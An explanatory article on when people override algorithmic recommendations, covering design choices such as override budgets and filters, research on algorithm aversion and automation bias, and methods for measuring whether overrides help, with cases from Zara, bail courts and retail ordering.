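# Human override of deployed optimisation systems: what it costs, what it adds and how designers limit it

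## What is an override, and what choices does a designer have?

An optimisation system is software that computes the decision expected to score best on a stated goal, such as profit or delivery time, within set constraints. Retailers use such systems to order stock and set prices, and public bodies use related scoring tools to rank households for housing or to sort reports of child neglect. Organisations usually set up an algorithm to make recommendations that a person can accept, adjust or reject, according to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* in the journal *Management Science*.

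A recommendation is the decision that the system proposes, or applies by default unless a person changes it. A person overrides a recommendation by replacing it with a different decision, and discretion is the freedom to do so. Adherence is the share of recommendations that people carry out unchanged. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) cites a consumer electronics company whose experts were overriding more than 80% of an inventory system's recommendations a year after the company introduced it. Adherence does not reflect the size of a change, so a change from 40 units to 41 lowers it as much as a change from 40 to 60. The paper, which studies price recommendations at the fashion retailer Zara, therefore analyses separately how often managers deviated from the recommendations and by how much.

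### An order for strawberries

Suppose a shop orders punnets of strawberries every evening for the next day. It pays £2 for a punnet, sells it for £5 and throws away whatever is left at closing time. From past sales, the ordering software forecasts that tomorrow's demand is equally likely to be any number between 10 and 60.

A punnet too few costs the shop £3 in lost profit, and a punnet too many costs it £2. The software therefore keeps adding punnets for as long as the chance of selling the next one, times £3, is greater than the chance of not selling it, times £2. The two sides balance when the order is large enough to meet demand on 3/(3 + 2), or 60%, of days. Sixty per cent of the way from 10 to 60 is 40, so the software proposes 40 punnets. (Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who faces the same choice every morning.)

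The manager changes the order from 40 punnets to 60. If the forecast is right, this override costs £20 a day on average, because an order of 40 sells 31 punnets and earns £75, while an order of 60 sells 35 and earns £55.

But perhaps the manager has heard that a school fair will take place across the road, and is sure that a fair would sell out any order up to 60. On a fair day 40 punnets earn £120 and 60 earn £180, so the override gains £60. The fair is private information, meaning a fact that the manager knows and the system's data do not contain. The manager does not need to be certain that the fair will take place. If its probability is p, and the old forecast holds otherwise, the expected gain from the override is 60p − 20(1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above one quarter.

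Or perhaps there is no fair, and the manager just dislikes empty shelves. The order is 60 either way, so head office cannot tell from the number alone whether it has gained £60 or lost £20.

Real ordering systems use far more data than this one. A Columbia Business School account of research on AI inventory planning lists past sales, demand forecasts, upcoming promotions, seasonality, supplier lead times, current stock and recent social media trends among the possible inputs. With more data in the system, the manager has less information that it lacks, but the data still won't include a fair that nobody entered into a database.

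### The trade-off

Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) describe the designer's problem as a trade-off in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*. Full override rights let human bias and noise into the decisions, while a ban on overrides may throw away valuable private information. Allowing overrides also has two other drawbacks.

One drawback of overrides is delay, since software can compute orders for thousands of products in the time a manager needs to think about one. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, cites a warning by Crootof and colleagues that a badly designed combination of person and machine can have the worst features of both, with the person slowing the algorithm and the person's bias making its results less consistent.

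The other is that the person may be pursuing a different goal from the one in the software. This is harder to judge than bias, because the software's goal may be the wrong one. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, describe homelessness services whose official policy puts the most vulnerable household first, but whose own evaluations favour the household that would benefit most from help, which is not always the same one. A caseworker who departs from the policy may have the facts right and be following the institution's other standard. The strawberry manager could have a similar defence. If customers who find an empty shelf never come back, a missing punnet costs more than £3, and the figure that head office gave the software is wrong.

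Why people override, and why they often fail to when they should, is a large subject of its own. The immediate difficulty for a designer is that the same permission lets someone override the system because they know about a local fair or because they dislike empty shelves.

### Advice and default

Software that only advises needs a person to act on its recommendation, while software that acts by default carries it out unless a person stops it. If the manager goes home without looking at the screen, nobody places an order with the first kind and there are no strawberries tomorrow. With the second kind, 40 punnets arrive.

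The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted a finer scale, with ten levels, in the *Automation* chapter of its 2003 human factors standard. At the lowest level, the system offers no help. At the next four, it offers a complete set of alternatives, a narrower selection, a single suggestion, and then an action that it carries out once the user approves. At the sixth, the system acts unless the user vetoes the action within a limited time, so its choice becomes the default. At the next three, it acts first and informs the user afterwards, if at all. At the highest level, it acts without any human intervention.

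Zara's price system advises country managers, who make the decisions. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, where an AI system conducts some customer service chats itself while workers supervise it. A single tool can also advise on some cases and set a default decision on others. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a risk model since August 2016 to help decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to take up, according to the county's page on the *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. For many reports the model only supplies a score. The software sets the decision to "screen in" for reports the model classes as high-risk, and to "screen out" for low-risk reports, which must score between 1 and 12 and involve no child under seven. Supervisors can override these defaults and regularly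 do, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

Advice and defaults are harder to distinguish in practice than in theory. If a person accepts a recommendation mainly because a computer produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if the person confirms it. The EDPS therefore advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it operated on its own.

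### From free override to enforcement

After choosing between advice and default, an organisation must decide how much discretion to give managers. The table lists the main designs, starting with the one that gives them the most.

| Design | What happens to the manager's 60 |
|---|---|
| Free override | The shop receives 60 punnets. |
| Override with a reason or approval | The shop receives 60 once the manager has written down why, or once a supervisor has agreed. |
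| Override budget | The shop receives 60, and the manager has one override fewer for the rest of the week. |
| Filter | A rule settles whether 60 is allowed. If the rule caps changes at ten punnets, the shop receives 50. |
| Enforcement | The shop receives 40. |

Zara chose to let managers override the tool freely within the company's general pricing rules. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca call this a strategic decision, as Zara wanted managers to adopt the tool voluntarily.

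Riley's *Overriding (In)justice* (2024) reports that in Virginia, officers who prepare pretrial reports on arrested people can override a risk assessment's recommendation to release or detain if they see sufficient aggravating or mitigating circumstances. They must then justify the override to the court in writing. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) goes further for decisions with legal effects or a high impact on a person's rights. It proposes that more than one person oversee such decisions independently, with a formal procedure for settling disagreements, and that the organisation record and analyse every override.

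An override budget is a fixed number of times that a person may override a system. In Pokharel and colleagues' formal definition, a default policy makes the decisions over T periods, and the person may replace at most K of them. If dₜ is 1 when the person overrides the policy in period t and 0 otherwise, the constraint is d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T ≤ K. Such a budget can exist without being announced. In homelessness services, an override moves a household from emergency shelter, the default, to scarce transitional housing. The number of available places, managers' scrutiny and the caseworker's own time all limit how often a caseworker can do that.

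Under enforcement, the organisation carries out the system's decision and the person on the spot cannot change it. People still shape the outcome by setting the goal, the constraints and the cost figures, and somebody can usually switch the system off. The EDPS checklist includes a "stop-the-line" power, the authority to halt an entire system when operators suspect a systematic fault, which is different from overriding one order. Designers in aviation have been wary of enforcement. Under the FAA standard, automation should not be able to veto a user's actions without leaving the user a way round it, except where the user has no time to decide.

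The order in the table is approximate. A budget of fifty overrides a week may never limit anyone, and requiring a supervisor's approval is in effect enforcement if the supervisor refuses every request. Poland's employment offices came close to enforcement between 2014 and 2019, when an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories of support. According to the EDPS, advisers had formal authority to override the category, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it because they feared scrutiny from above.

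People can also exercise discretion where the design gives them none. Riley uses "override" broadly to cover any step by which officers shift the inputs or outputs of the risk assessment, whether or not it leaves a digital trace. For instance, whether a defendant counts as employed depends partly on how an officer reads a rule about working 20 hours a week, and the answer affects the score. A strawberry manager under enforcement could record ten good punnets as spoiled and wait for the software to replace them. Some firms deliberately let people change the inputs. In a field experiment by Kesavan and colleagues, which the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises, a US chain of car-parts shops let people adjust the inputs to the forecast while the inventory algorithm worked out the orders.

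### What a filter can act on

A filter is a rule that determines which recommendations people see, which ones they may override, or which of their overrides take effect. The rule applies at a different stage in each case.

A designer can filter what the software shows a person before they decide. The software might display a recommendation only for products on which managers tend to do badly alone, or offer three order sizes instead of one. This stage matters because designers often focus on predicting outcomes and don't model how the advice will change the person's decision, as McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) point out in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*. Complementarity means that the person and system together do better than either alone. However, a filter may leave out the right answer, and according to the FAA standard, problems can arise when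 a user is restricted to the automated options and none of them fits the situation.

A filter limits the changes a person can make while they are deciding. It can lock some products and leave others open, permit changes in one direction only, or cap their size. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) studied a cap that let people modify an algorithm's forecast only slightly. Such a filter resembles a guardrail, which is a fixed limit on what the system, or a person using it, may do. At Zara, no price can rise during a clearance sale, and a group of products that cost more than another in the regular season can never become the cheaper of the two. Company policy sets these limits, and they apply to the system's recommendation as well.

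A designer can filter changes after the person submits them, so that only some take effect. If the manager changes 40 to 60, a rule then accepts the change or restores the 40. The rule might accept increases only for products on which managers' past increases have earned money. The manager can still propose any change, and the firm sees every proposal, including those it rejects.

Designers can combine different limits on overrides. Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment with 553 workers at a Chinese operator of smart vending machines. One group could not override the restocking system, another could override it freely, and a third could make no more than two downward changes per machine. The third group's limit combines an override budget with a rule about direction. The formal argument for such limits is that they push people to save their overrides for the cases that matter most.

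### Who decides and who bears the result

The person who can override the system may be senior or junior. At Zara it is one manager per country, supported by a small pricing committee. In the vending company it is the front-line workers. In Allegheny County the intake supervisor can reverse a default shown to the call screener. In Virginia the pretrial officer may override the recommendation, and the judge then makes the final decision and may depart from what the officer sent.

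Sometimes the person who overrides also lives with the outcome. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes an automated investment adviser that proposes trades when a client's portfolio drifts too far from its target. The client may ignore the proposal, and any gain or loss is theirs. More often the two are different people. Zara's shareholders bear the cost of a bad markdown, which affects the country manager only through the company's response. In public services, the person who decides is even further removed from the outcome. An official's choice can keep a defendant in jail or a household in a shelter, and Riley points out that pretrial officers make their choices outside the courtroom, far from public scrutiny.

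Pay can narrow this distance or leave it as it is. During the Alibaba experiment, the company paid workers by volume for chats the AI system could handle, whether the system or the worker handled them, so a worker earned no more for taking over a chat from the AI. For chats that only people could handle, the company multiplied the piece rate by a quality bonus.

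## Why do people override a recommendation, or fail to?

The best reason for overriding a recommendation is private information. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. A sociologist's equation gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. Nobody would stick with the equation, although there is nothing wrong with it. Broken legs are too rare to appear much in records of past cinema visits, so the equation has no term for them.

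Meehl's case is unusually clear because the doctor is certain about the leg, and the leg is enough to decide the outcome. Most facts that prompt an override are less certain and less decisive. If the strawberry manager orders 60 punnets instead of 40 at every rumour of a school fair, only some of those orders will pay off. When one rumour in ten is true, each override loses £12 on average (a tenth of the £60 gain minus nine tenths of the £20 loss).

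Meehl's own book reviewed 20 forecasting studies, on subjects such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that algorithms mostly did better than people. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) describes this review and cites a later analysis of 136 studies of health and behaviour, in which algorithms beat human forecasters by 10% on average. Any exceptions people noticed in these comparisons usually did not make up for their other errors.

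### Costs that the software leaves out

A manager may have a good reason to change an order even without a better forecast than the software's. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar et al., 2010) studied a supermarket chain whose software proposed orders to store managers. The managers regularly moved orders from peak days to quieter ones. The software ignored the cost of handling goods in the store, but unpacking deliveries and filling shelves was harder on busy days.

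Such an override is a mistake by the software's measure, but it can be an improvement once the cost of shelf work is included. It would be a loss if the managers were only sparing themselves work that the company was paying them to do. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca list this study among several in which people improved the algorithm after learning why its users deviated from it. Another study they list is about packing workers at Alibaba, who sometimes chose a larger box than the software proposed.

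### Distrust after a visible error

People also reject a system's advice when they have no extra facts and no different goal. Dietvorst and colleagues isolated this behaviour by giving people the same data as a statistical model. In the first of their five studies, 361 participants played an admissions officer and predicted how well real MBA students had done compared with their classmates. Each participant then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students. The bonus was $1 for every forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual result.

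Before choosing, one group saw the results of 15 of the model's forecasts. Another group made 15 forecasts and saw how those turned out, a third saw both sets of results, and a control group saw neither.

People's forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's in the MBA task, and 90–97% more in two further studies, where participants ranked US states by airline passengers. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both sets of results, and 83% of them saw the model do better. Yet in every study that made the comparison, people who had seen both were less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it perform. Dietvorst and colleagues call this preference for an inferior human forecaster "algorithm aversion".

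Participants who saw the model make errors lost confidence in it, but those who saw their own larger errors did not become significantly less confident in themselves. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale in the control group and 2.49 in the group that had watched the model.

High expectations may be part of the reason. In the largest study, the control group thought that the model would rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when it could get only six right. But disappointment that the model was imperfect does not explain everything. Even participants who still thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right chose it less often if they had seen it perform (55%) than if they had not (63%).

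These participants made a single choice that covered all their remaining forecasts, whereas a shop manager can accept most recommendations and change a few. The difference matters because Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people use imperfect algorithms more if they can modify the results. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* replicated this finding.

People do not always start out averse to algorithms. In six experiments reported in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. This fits fairly well with the aversion studies, where participants who had not yet seen the model make mistakes were also more confident in it than in the human forecaster. An organisation that measures its staff's trust in a new system at launch may therefore get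 a figure that is too high, because staff have not yet seen the system make mistakes.

### The wish to look competent

Some people ignore good advice because of who is watching. Almog (2025) tested this in *Barriers to AI Adoption* with 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market. Each worker sorted images into categories and, after giving an answer, saw an AI system's recommendation and could switch to it. A human resources specialist rated the workers, and roughly the 30% rated highest could expect an invitation to repeat the job at double pay.

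The specialist saw how many of each worker's final answers were correct and, for some workers, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see. They also knew the specialist had been told to judge how accurate they would be in another round of the same task, with the same AI assistance.

Workers switched answers in 30.5% of cases when their reliance on the AI was private and in 26.2% when it was visible. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% when reliance was private to 76.4% when it was visible. Workers under observation spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but they got no more of them right and became no better at judging which recommendations to accept.

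Almog then let the workers choose whether their public profile would compliment their hard work, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement. More than twice as many chose confidence when the profile would also reveal whether they had used the AI more or less than average. They had reason to worry about how their use of the AI would look. Almog rehired some workers to rate others, and these raters penalised three extra switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer, although the raters' pay depended only on the rated worker's later accuracy.

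*Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) uses a theoretical model to show how people can override an algorithm when they should follow it, even if everyone understands the algorithm. In the model, skilled workers have better information than the algorithm and should sometimes override it, while unskilled workers have worse information and never should. A worker who always follows the algorithm therefore looks unskilled, so unskilled workers override it too, and their forecasts get worse. If this is right, a company that monitors how often its staff accept recommendations could cause some of the bad overrides it is trying to detect.

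### Old habits at Zara

Before Zara introduced new pricing software, its country managers usually cut a clearance price when the stock looked likely to outlast the sale. They also liked to merge price categories, which left them with fewer prices to set. The software instead recommended prices to maximise revenue, which can mean leaving some clothes unsold. A pilot in 2008 had raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Since managers earned more when revenue rose, Zara expected them to follow the recommendations voluntarily.

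In the winter 2010 sales, managers followed 61.0% of price recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46.4% in countries where franchises ran them. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that the deviations resembled managers' old pricing habit. The median recommendation was to leave a price unchanged, while the median decision was to cut it by about 20%. Managers deviated more often, and by more, when the stock was likely to last longer.

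Workload had a less consistent effect. With each additional price category in a product group, managers in countries with Zara's own shops became 2.6 percentage points more likely to deviate from the recommendation, while franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that franchise managers left the harder problems to the software. The other managers worked side by side at headquarters and may have felt a need to prove themselves. That would fit Almog's result, but the Zara data cannot confirm it.

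From the summer sales of 2011, Zara's software showed managers the revenue earned so far as a share of what the initial stock would have fetched at full price. This had no significant effect on adherence. A year later, Zara added the manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year. Adherence at franchises then rose by about 9.5 percentage points compared with countries where Zara runs its own shops. Perhaps managers could not tell whether a score of, say, 40 was good until they could compare it with the previous year's.

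Zara introduced each change everywhere at once, not in a randomised experiment, so another event that affected only franchises in 2012 could account for part of the rise. Adherence rose by 15.3 points among the quarter of franchise managers who had followed the software least, and fell by 4.7 points among the quarter who had followed it most. Some of that convergence may be chance, since people with extreme scores in one period tend to score closer to the average in the next.

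### A say in the forecast

*When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* describes software that Kawaguchi developed for a company that runs drinks machines in Tokyo. Each week the software proposed which drinks to stock in each machine, and it learned from the resulting sales. It raised revenue in simulations but not in the field, because on average the workers did not follow it, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023). The workers had a financial incentive to sell more. According to an earlier summary (HKUST, 2022), the main reason they gave for not following the advice was the extra work it created, and high performers were especially likely to ignore it.

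Kawaguchi also asked workers to predict the sales of new products and used their predictions as the algorithm's starting values. Workers then followed the advice more, though the 2023 summary describes the gain as slight. High performers, who had been the most reluctant to follow it, became more likely than others to do so.

It is not obvious why this worked. Workers may accept advice more readily when they have helped produce it. Or the predictions may have contained private information that improved the advice. A third possibility is that the algorithm's proposals moved closer to what the workers already wanted to do, in which case adherence would rise even if trust in the software did not.

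### Accepting bad advice

People can also follow recommendations too often. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a system's output and miss errors despite having the information to catch them. In *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, Liel and Zalmanson ran four studies in which 1,445 online workers classified images. The tasks were straightforward, but substantial shares of the workers followed incorrect AI recommendations. Liel and Zalmanson attribute this partly to social pressure, because workers treat an algorithm as a legitimate authority at work. Almog's freelancers did a similar job but felt pressure in the opposite direction, so the effect of social pressure probably depends on what workers think their employer wants to see.

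Saving effort is another motive, and it becomes stronger as the system improves. Dell'Acqua explains this with a simple model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. A recruiter must decide whether a candidate is good enough, and gains 1 from a correct decision. The recruiter can rely on the AI's signal, or study the application at a cost C and be sure of the answer. Studying it is worthwhile only if the probability that the candidate is good enough, given the signal, lies between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1, the recruiter studies applications where that probability is between 10% and 90% and follows the AI on the rest. A more accurate AI produces more probabilities near 0% or 100%, so the recruiter studies fewer applications and catches fewer of the AI's remaining mistakes.

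Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua could check the recruiters' judgements. Recruiters worked alone or with one of three tools, and those with a tool learned its accuracy from the instructions. The results below cover the last 32 applications, after a training period, and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

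| Tool | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 75% tool spent about 50% longer on each application than the others, which fits the model. There is only thin evidence for Dell'Acqua's further conclusion that they made better decisions than those with the 85% tool. The difference in the share of correct decisions could easily be due to chance, and the difference is borderline statistically significant only on a ten-point measure that also counts how confident the recruiters were. The experiment does show that raising the tool's accuracy from 75% to 85% produced no detectable gain in the recruiters' decisions.

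The model cannot explain the last row. Recruiters using the perfect tool had read in the instructions that it was right more than 99% of the time, but they still overrode it in about 15% of cases, always wrongly. Experienced recruiters gained less from this tool than those with little experience. With the 75% tool, experienced recruiters improved the most, probably because they were more willing to think for themselves, which helps only when the tool makes mistakes.

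### Admissions officers and their scores

Experts in a real institution may respond less to a score than these experiments suggest. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They trained two models to predict admission, one on a single year of past decisions and one on two years. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave 73% of applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10. For each applicant, admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random.

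If officers relied heavily on the score, applicants would be admitted more often when the higher of their two scores appeared on the screen. The difference in admission rates was 0.42 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero, and it did not grow steadily with the gap between the scores. Lee and colleagues can rule out effects of more than about one percentage point. Because the university admitted only about 4% of the applicants on whom the models disagreed, a one-point effect would still have raised an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

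It is also unclear whether the officers ignored the score or used it but discounted small differences. The university had presented it as a rough guide to which files deserved early attention, with no cut-off at any stage, and officers also had essays and recommendation letters to read. Admissions decisions have no agreed right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether officers would have caught a bad score. Still, the result shows that automation bias is not inevitable when people work with an algorithm, at least where the institution expects them to use their own judgement.

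### Too often and too seldom at once

A workforce can be both too suspicious of a tool, overriding it when it is right, and too trusting, following it when it is wrong. The recruiters whose tool was 85% accurate are an example. Out of 100 applications, they followed the tool on about 74 and overrode it on 26. They made about 74 correct decisions, where following the tool every time would have given them 85. These averages imply that roughly 18 of the 26 overrides replaced a correct recommendation and only 8 replaced a wrong one. Since the tool made 15 mistakes, the recruiters let about 7 of them through.

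Most causes of overriding have little to do with whether a particular recommendation is wrong. A manager who dislikes leftover stock, or who wants to look decisive, will change good recommendations along with bad ones. The same is true of the causes of acceptance, since a tired manager accepts whatever is on the screen. Private information is different because it helps a manager identify where the system is likely to be wrong, but the manager has to be paying attention to use it.

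The strawberry manager might add 20 punnets on four ordinary days because empty shelves look bad, and lose £80. On the fifth day there is a fair, but the manager is busy with a broken fridge, accepts the proposed 40 punnets and misses a gain of £60. Telling the manager to trust the software more could save the £80 without recovering the £60, while telling them to trust it less might do the reverse.

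How well people choose which recommendations to override varies between settings. Lee and colleagues cite a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues of a child-welfare hotline, where staff were less likely to follow the algorithm when the score on their screen was wrong, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. They also cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to step in when the recommendation was among the least accurate. An adherence rate would not show this difference, because it measures how many recommendations people changed, not which ones.

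## How can anyone tell whether an override was right?

When a person overrides a system, only the person's decision is tried. If a shop sets the price of a coat at £40 after the software proposed £60, nobody finds out how many coats would have sold at £60.

Sometimes a manager can work out what the software's choice would have earned. Suppose a manager orders 60 punnets of strawberries instead of the software's 40, and sells 52. Demand was therefore 52, so the software's 40 would have sold out and earned £120. The 60 earned £140, so the override gained £20. But suppose the manager orders 30 punnets and sells the last one at noon, earning £90. The software's 40 would have earned £120 if ten more customers wanted strawberries, and £70 if none did. The manager can't tell which, because nobody counts the customers who leave without buying anything.

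Knowing both outcomes for one day doesn't show whether the override was a good decision. Ordering 60 punnets on an ordinary day earns £20 less on average than ordering 40, but it earns more on about one such day in four, when demand exceeds 48. An organisation therefore has to judge overrides by their average effect over many cases.

### The value of overrides

The value per case, V, of letting people override a system is

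V = s × g − c

where s is the share of cases that people override, g is the average gain in those cases from using the person's decision instead of the system's, and c is the average cost of review time per case. People spend review time on the recommendations they accept, too. The gain should include everything the organisation cares about, such as the work of filling shelves, even if the software ignores it.

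Most organisations can record s and estimate c. Estimating g is harder because they see only the result of the decision that was carried out, not what the alternative would have produced. Comparing the results of overridden cases with those of accepted ones can mislead, because people tend to override unusual cases, which might have turned out differently whoever made the decision.

Suppose a chain of 100 strawberry shops opens from Tuesday to Saturday. Demand is 20 punnets higher on Saturdays, so the software proposes 60 punnets instead of the usual 40. Managers accept the weekday orders but raise every Saturday order to 80. Head office notices that overridden orders earn £115 on average and accepted orders £75, and concludes that each override adds £40.

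For every override, head office then has a computer pick at random, with equal odds, whether the shop receives the manager's 80 punnets or the software's 60.

| Orders | Average profit |
|---|---|
| Tuesday to Friday, recommendation accepted | £75 |
| Saturday, override takes effect | £115 |
| Saturday, override blocked | £135 |

The overrides lose £20 each, but they looked good because Saturdays are profitable anyway. If managers override one order in five and spend 50p worth of time reviewing each order, V is 0.2 × (−£20) − £0.50, or −£4.50 per order. Across the chain's 500 weekly orders, that is a loss of £2,250 a week. The shortcut can also make good overrides look bad, because managers who step in mainly on bad days may improve the results and still have lower profits on those days than on others.

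An analyst could try to compare only similar days, but that requires data on whatever prompted the override. If a manager acted on private information, such as news of a school fair, the data do not contain it. A coin toss avoids this problem because fairs are equally likely to fall in either group.

The trial needs to run for several weeks because, with about 50 shops in each group, chance alone would typically shift the difference between the groups by about £12 on a single Saturday, but by about £6 when averaged over four. Both figures would be larger if the same weather affected every shop. Blocking also loses the gains from good overrides, and managers who notice it may exaggerate their changes or stop proposing any. Zalando, an online fashion retailer, has nevertheless tried blocking some of its staff's overrides.

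### Sixty-two bail judges

Because a court can hardly randomise whether a judge's ruling takes effect, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, use the way one court assigns its cases as a substitute. Their 2023 working paper covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020.

Bail judges there decide whether a defendant goes free before trial. By law they may consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. An algorithm scores this risk from the defendant's age, criminal record and current charges, and recommends detention in about 16% of cases. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

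Defendants whom judges released against the algorithm's advice had fewer previous arrests and convictions than those whom judges detained in line with it. The outcome is also missing for everyone in jail, since they had no chance to miss a court date.

There is a further complication, because a judge may override the algorithm without disagreeing about who is risky. Some judges are just willing to release more people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, the benchmark is the misconduct rate that would have resulted from releasing the 80% with the lowest scores. That group includes some people whom the judge detained, so the researchers had to estimate its misconduct rate:

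1. They took all defendants with scores up to a certain cut-off. Within a given shift, chance largely determined which judge a defendant got, so the judges saw similar mixes of people.
2. For each judge, they calculated the share of this group that the judge released, and the misconduct rate among those released. A judge who released the whole group would reveal its misconduct rate directly.
3. They fitted a straight line through the judges' results and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This gave a misconduct rate of 13.8% for the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and 14.7% for all defendants.
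4. They repeated this for other cut-offs and compared each judge's actual misconduct rate with the algorithm's estimated rate.

The working paper "Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" estimates that 90% of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. The published version in the *Review of Economic Studies* reports the same shares. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points.

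About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing defendants at random, although the standard error is 14 points. Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% for all defendants. If both figures are right, the defendants whom judges detained were on average less risky than those they released.

The result depends on extending the line correctly, but it did not have to extend far because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge, and assumed the best or worst about everyone beyond that point, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The judges also do not seem to have been concentrating on the most serious risks. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse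 than the algorithm.

However, this comparison does not measure g exactly. It holds each judge's release rate fixed, so it leaves out any benefit or harm from releasing more or fewer people than the algorithm recommends. It also averages over each judge's decisions, so a judge who did worse than the algorithm overall may still have made many good overrides.

### What the better judges did differently

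Some judges were consistently better than others. A judge whose misconduct rate was one point worse than the algorithm's in the first half of their cases was, on average, 0.69 points worse in the second half.

Angelova and colleagues compared the judges who had very probably done worse than the algorithm with the other, better judges. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar records. Years of experience, gender, race and political affiliation did not predict which group a judge belonged to, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

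The better and weaker judges seem to differ mainly in how they used private information. Judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, so the researchers could see most of what the judges knew. The weaker judges were much less likely than the better ones to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact is a good predictor of risk. They were more likely to release defendants with aggravating factors, such as a perceived threat to the community, which do predict misconduct.

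The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, drug use and financial resources.

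These comparisons are only suggestive. The better group includes every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so some of its members may well have done worse. The judges in this group also more often required supervision or imposed drug and alcohol conditions. These requirements may have prevented misconduct, so the judges were not necessarily better at predicting it.

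### Making overrides harder at random

An organisation that cannot block overrides may still be able to discourage them in a randomly chosen group. Suppose the strawberry chain picks half its shops at random and asks their managers to write down a reason for every override. These managers override 10% of orders, compared with 20% elsewhere, and their shops make £1 more profit per order on average. The rule prevented overrides on 10% of orders, so each prevented override would have lost an average of £1 ÷ 0.10, or £10.

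Economists call this the instrumental variables method, and the rule about reasons is the instrument. The instrument must change how often people override without affecting the outcome in any other way, so the calculation is wrong if writing reasons keeps managers from serving customers. The method also assumes that the rule does not make anyone override an order they would otherwise have accepted. The £10 applies only to overrides that managers gave up because they had to explain them, which may be the ones they were least sure about.

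Judges can also serve as an instrument, because some release more people than others. But the standard method then assumes that a lenient judge releases everyone a stricter judge would release. Angelova and colleagues avoided this method because that assumption effectively requires judges to be equally good at predicting misconduct.

Chung, Bayoh and colleagues used the method in *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (2026) to study a system that allocates free medicines to public clinics in Sierra Leone. The government introduced the system in five of 16 districts, chosen at random, in the second quarter of 2023. District pharmacists could override the allocations but mostly followed them.

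This study also lacked data on one outcome, unmet demand, because clinics do not record patients who leave without medicine. The researchers instead measured consumption, meaning the medicine that patients received. If demand is fixed and clinics do not waste stock, every extra unit consumed reduces unmet demand by one unit. Consumption in the five districts was an estimated 19% higher than it would have been without the system.

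Two of the districts followed the system less closely than the others, probably because of logistical and communication problems. Those problems could also have reduced consumption directly, so a simple comparison between the five districts would be misleading. Chung and colleagues instead used the random choice of districts as an instrument for compliance and estimated a 37% gain where staff followed the recommendations.

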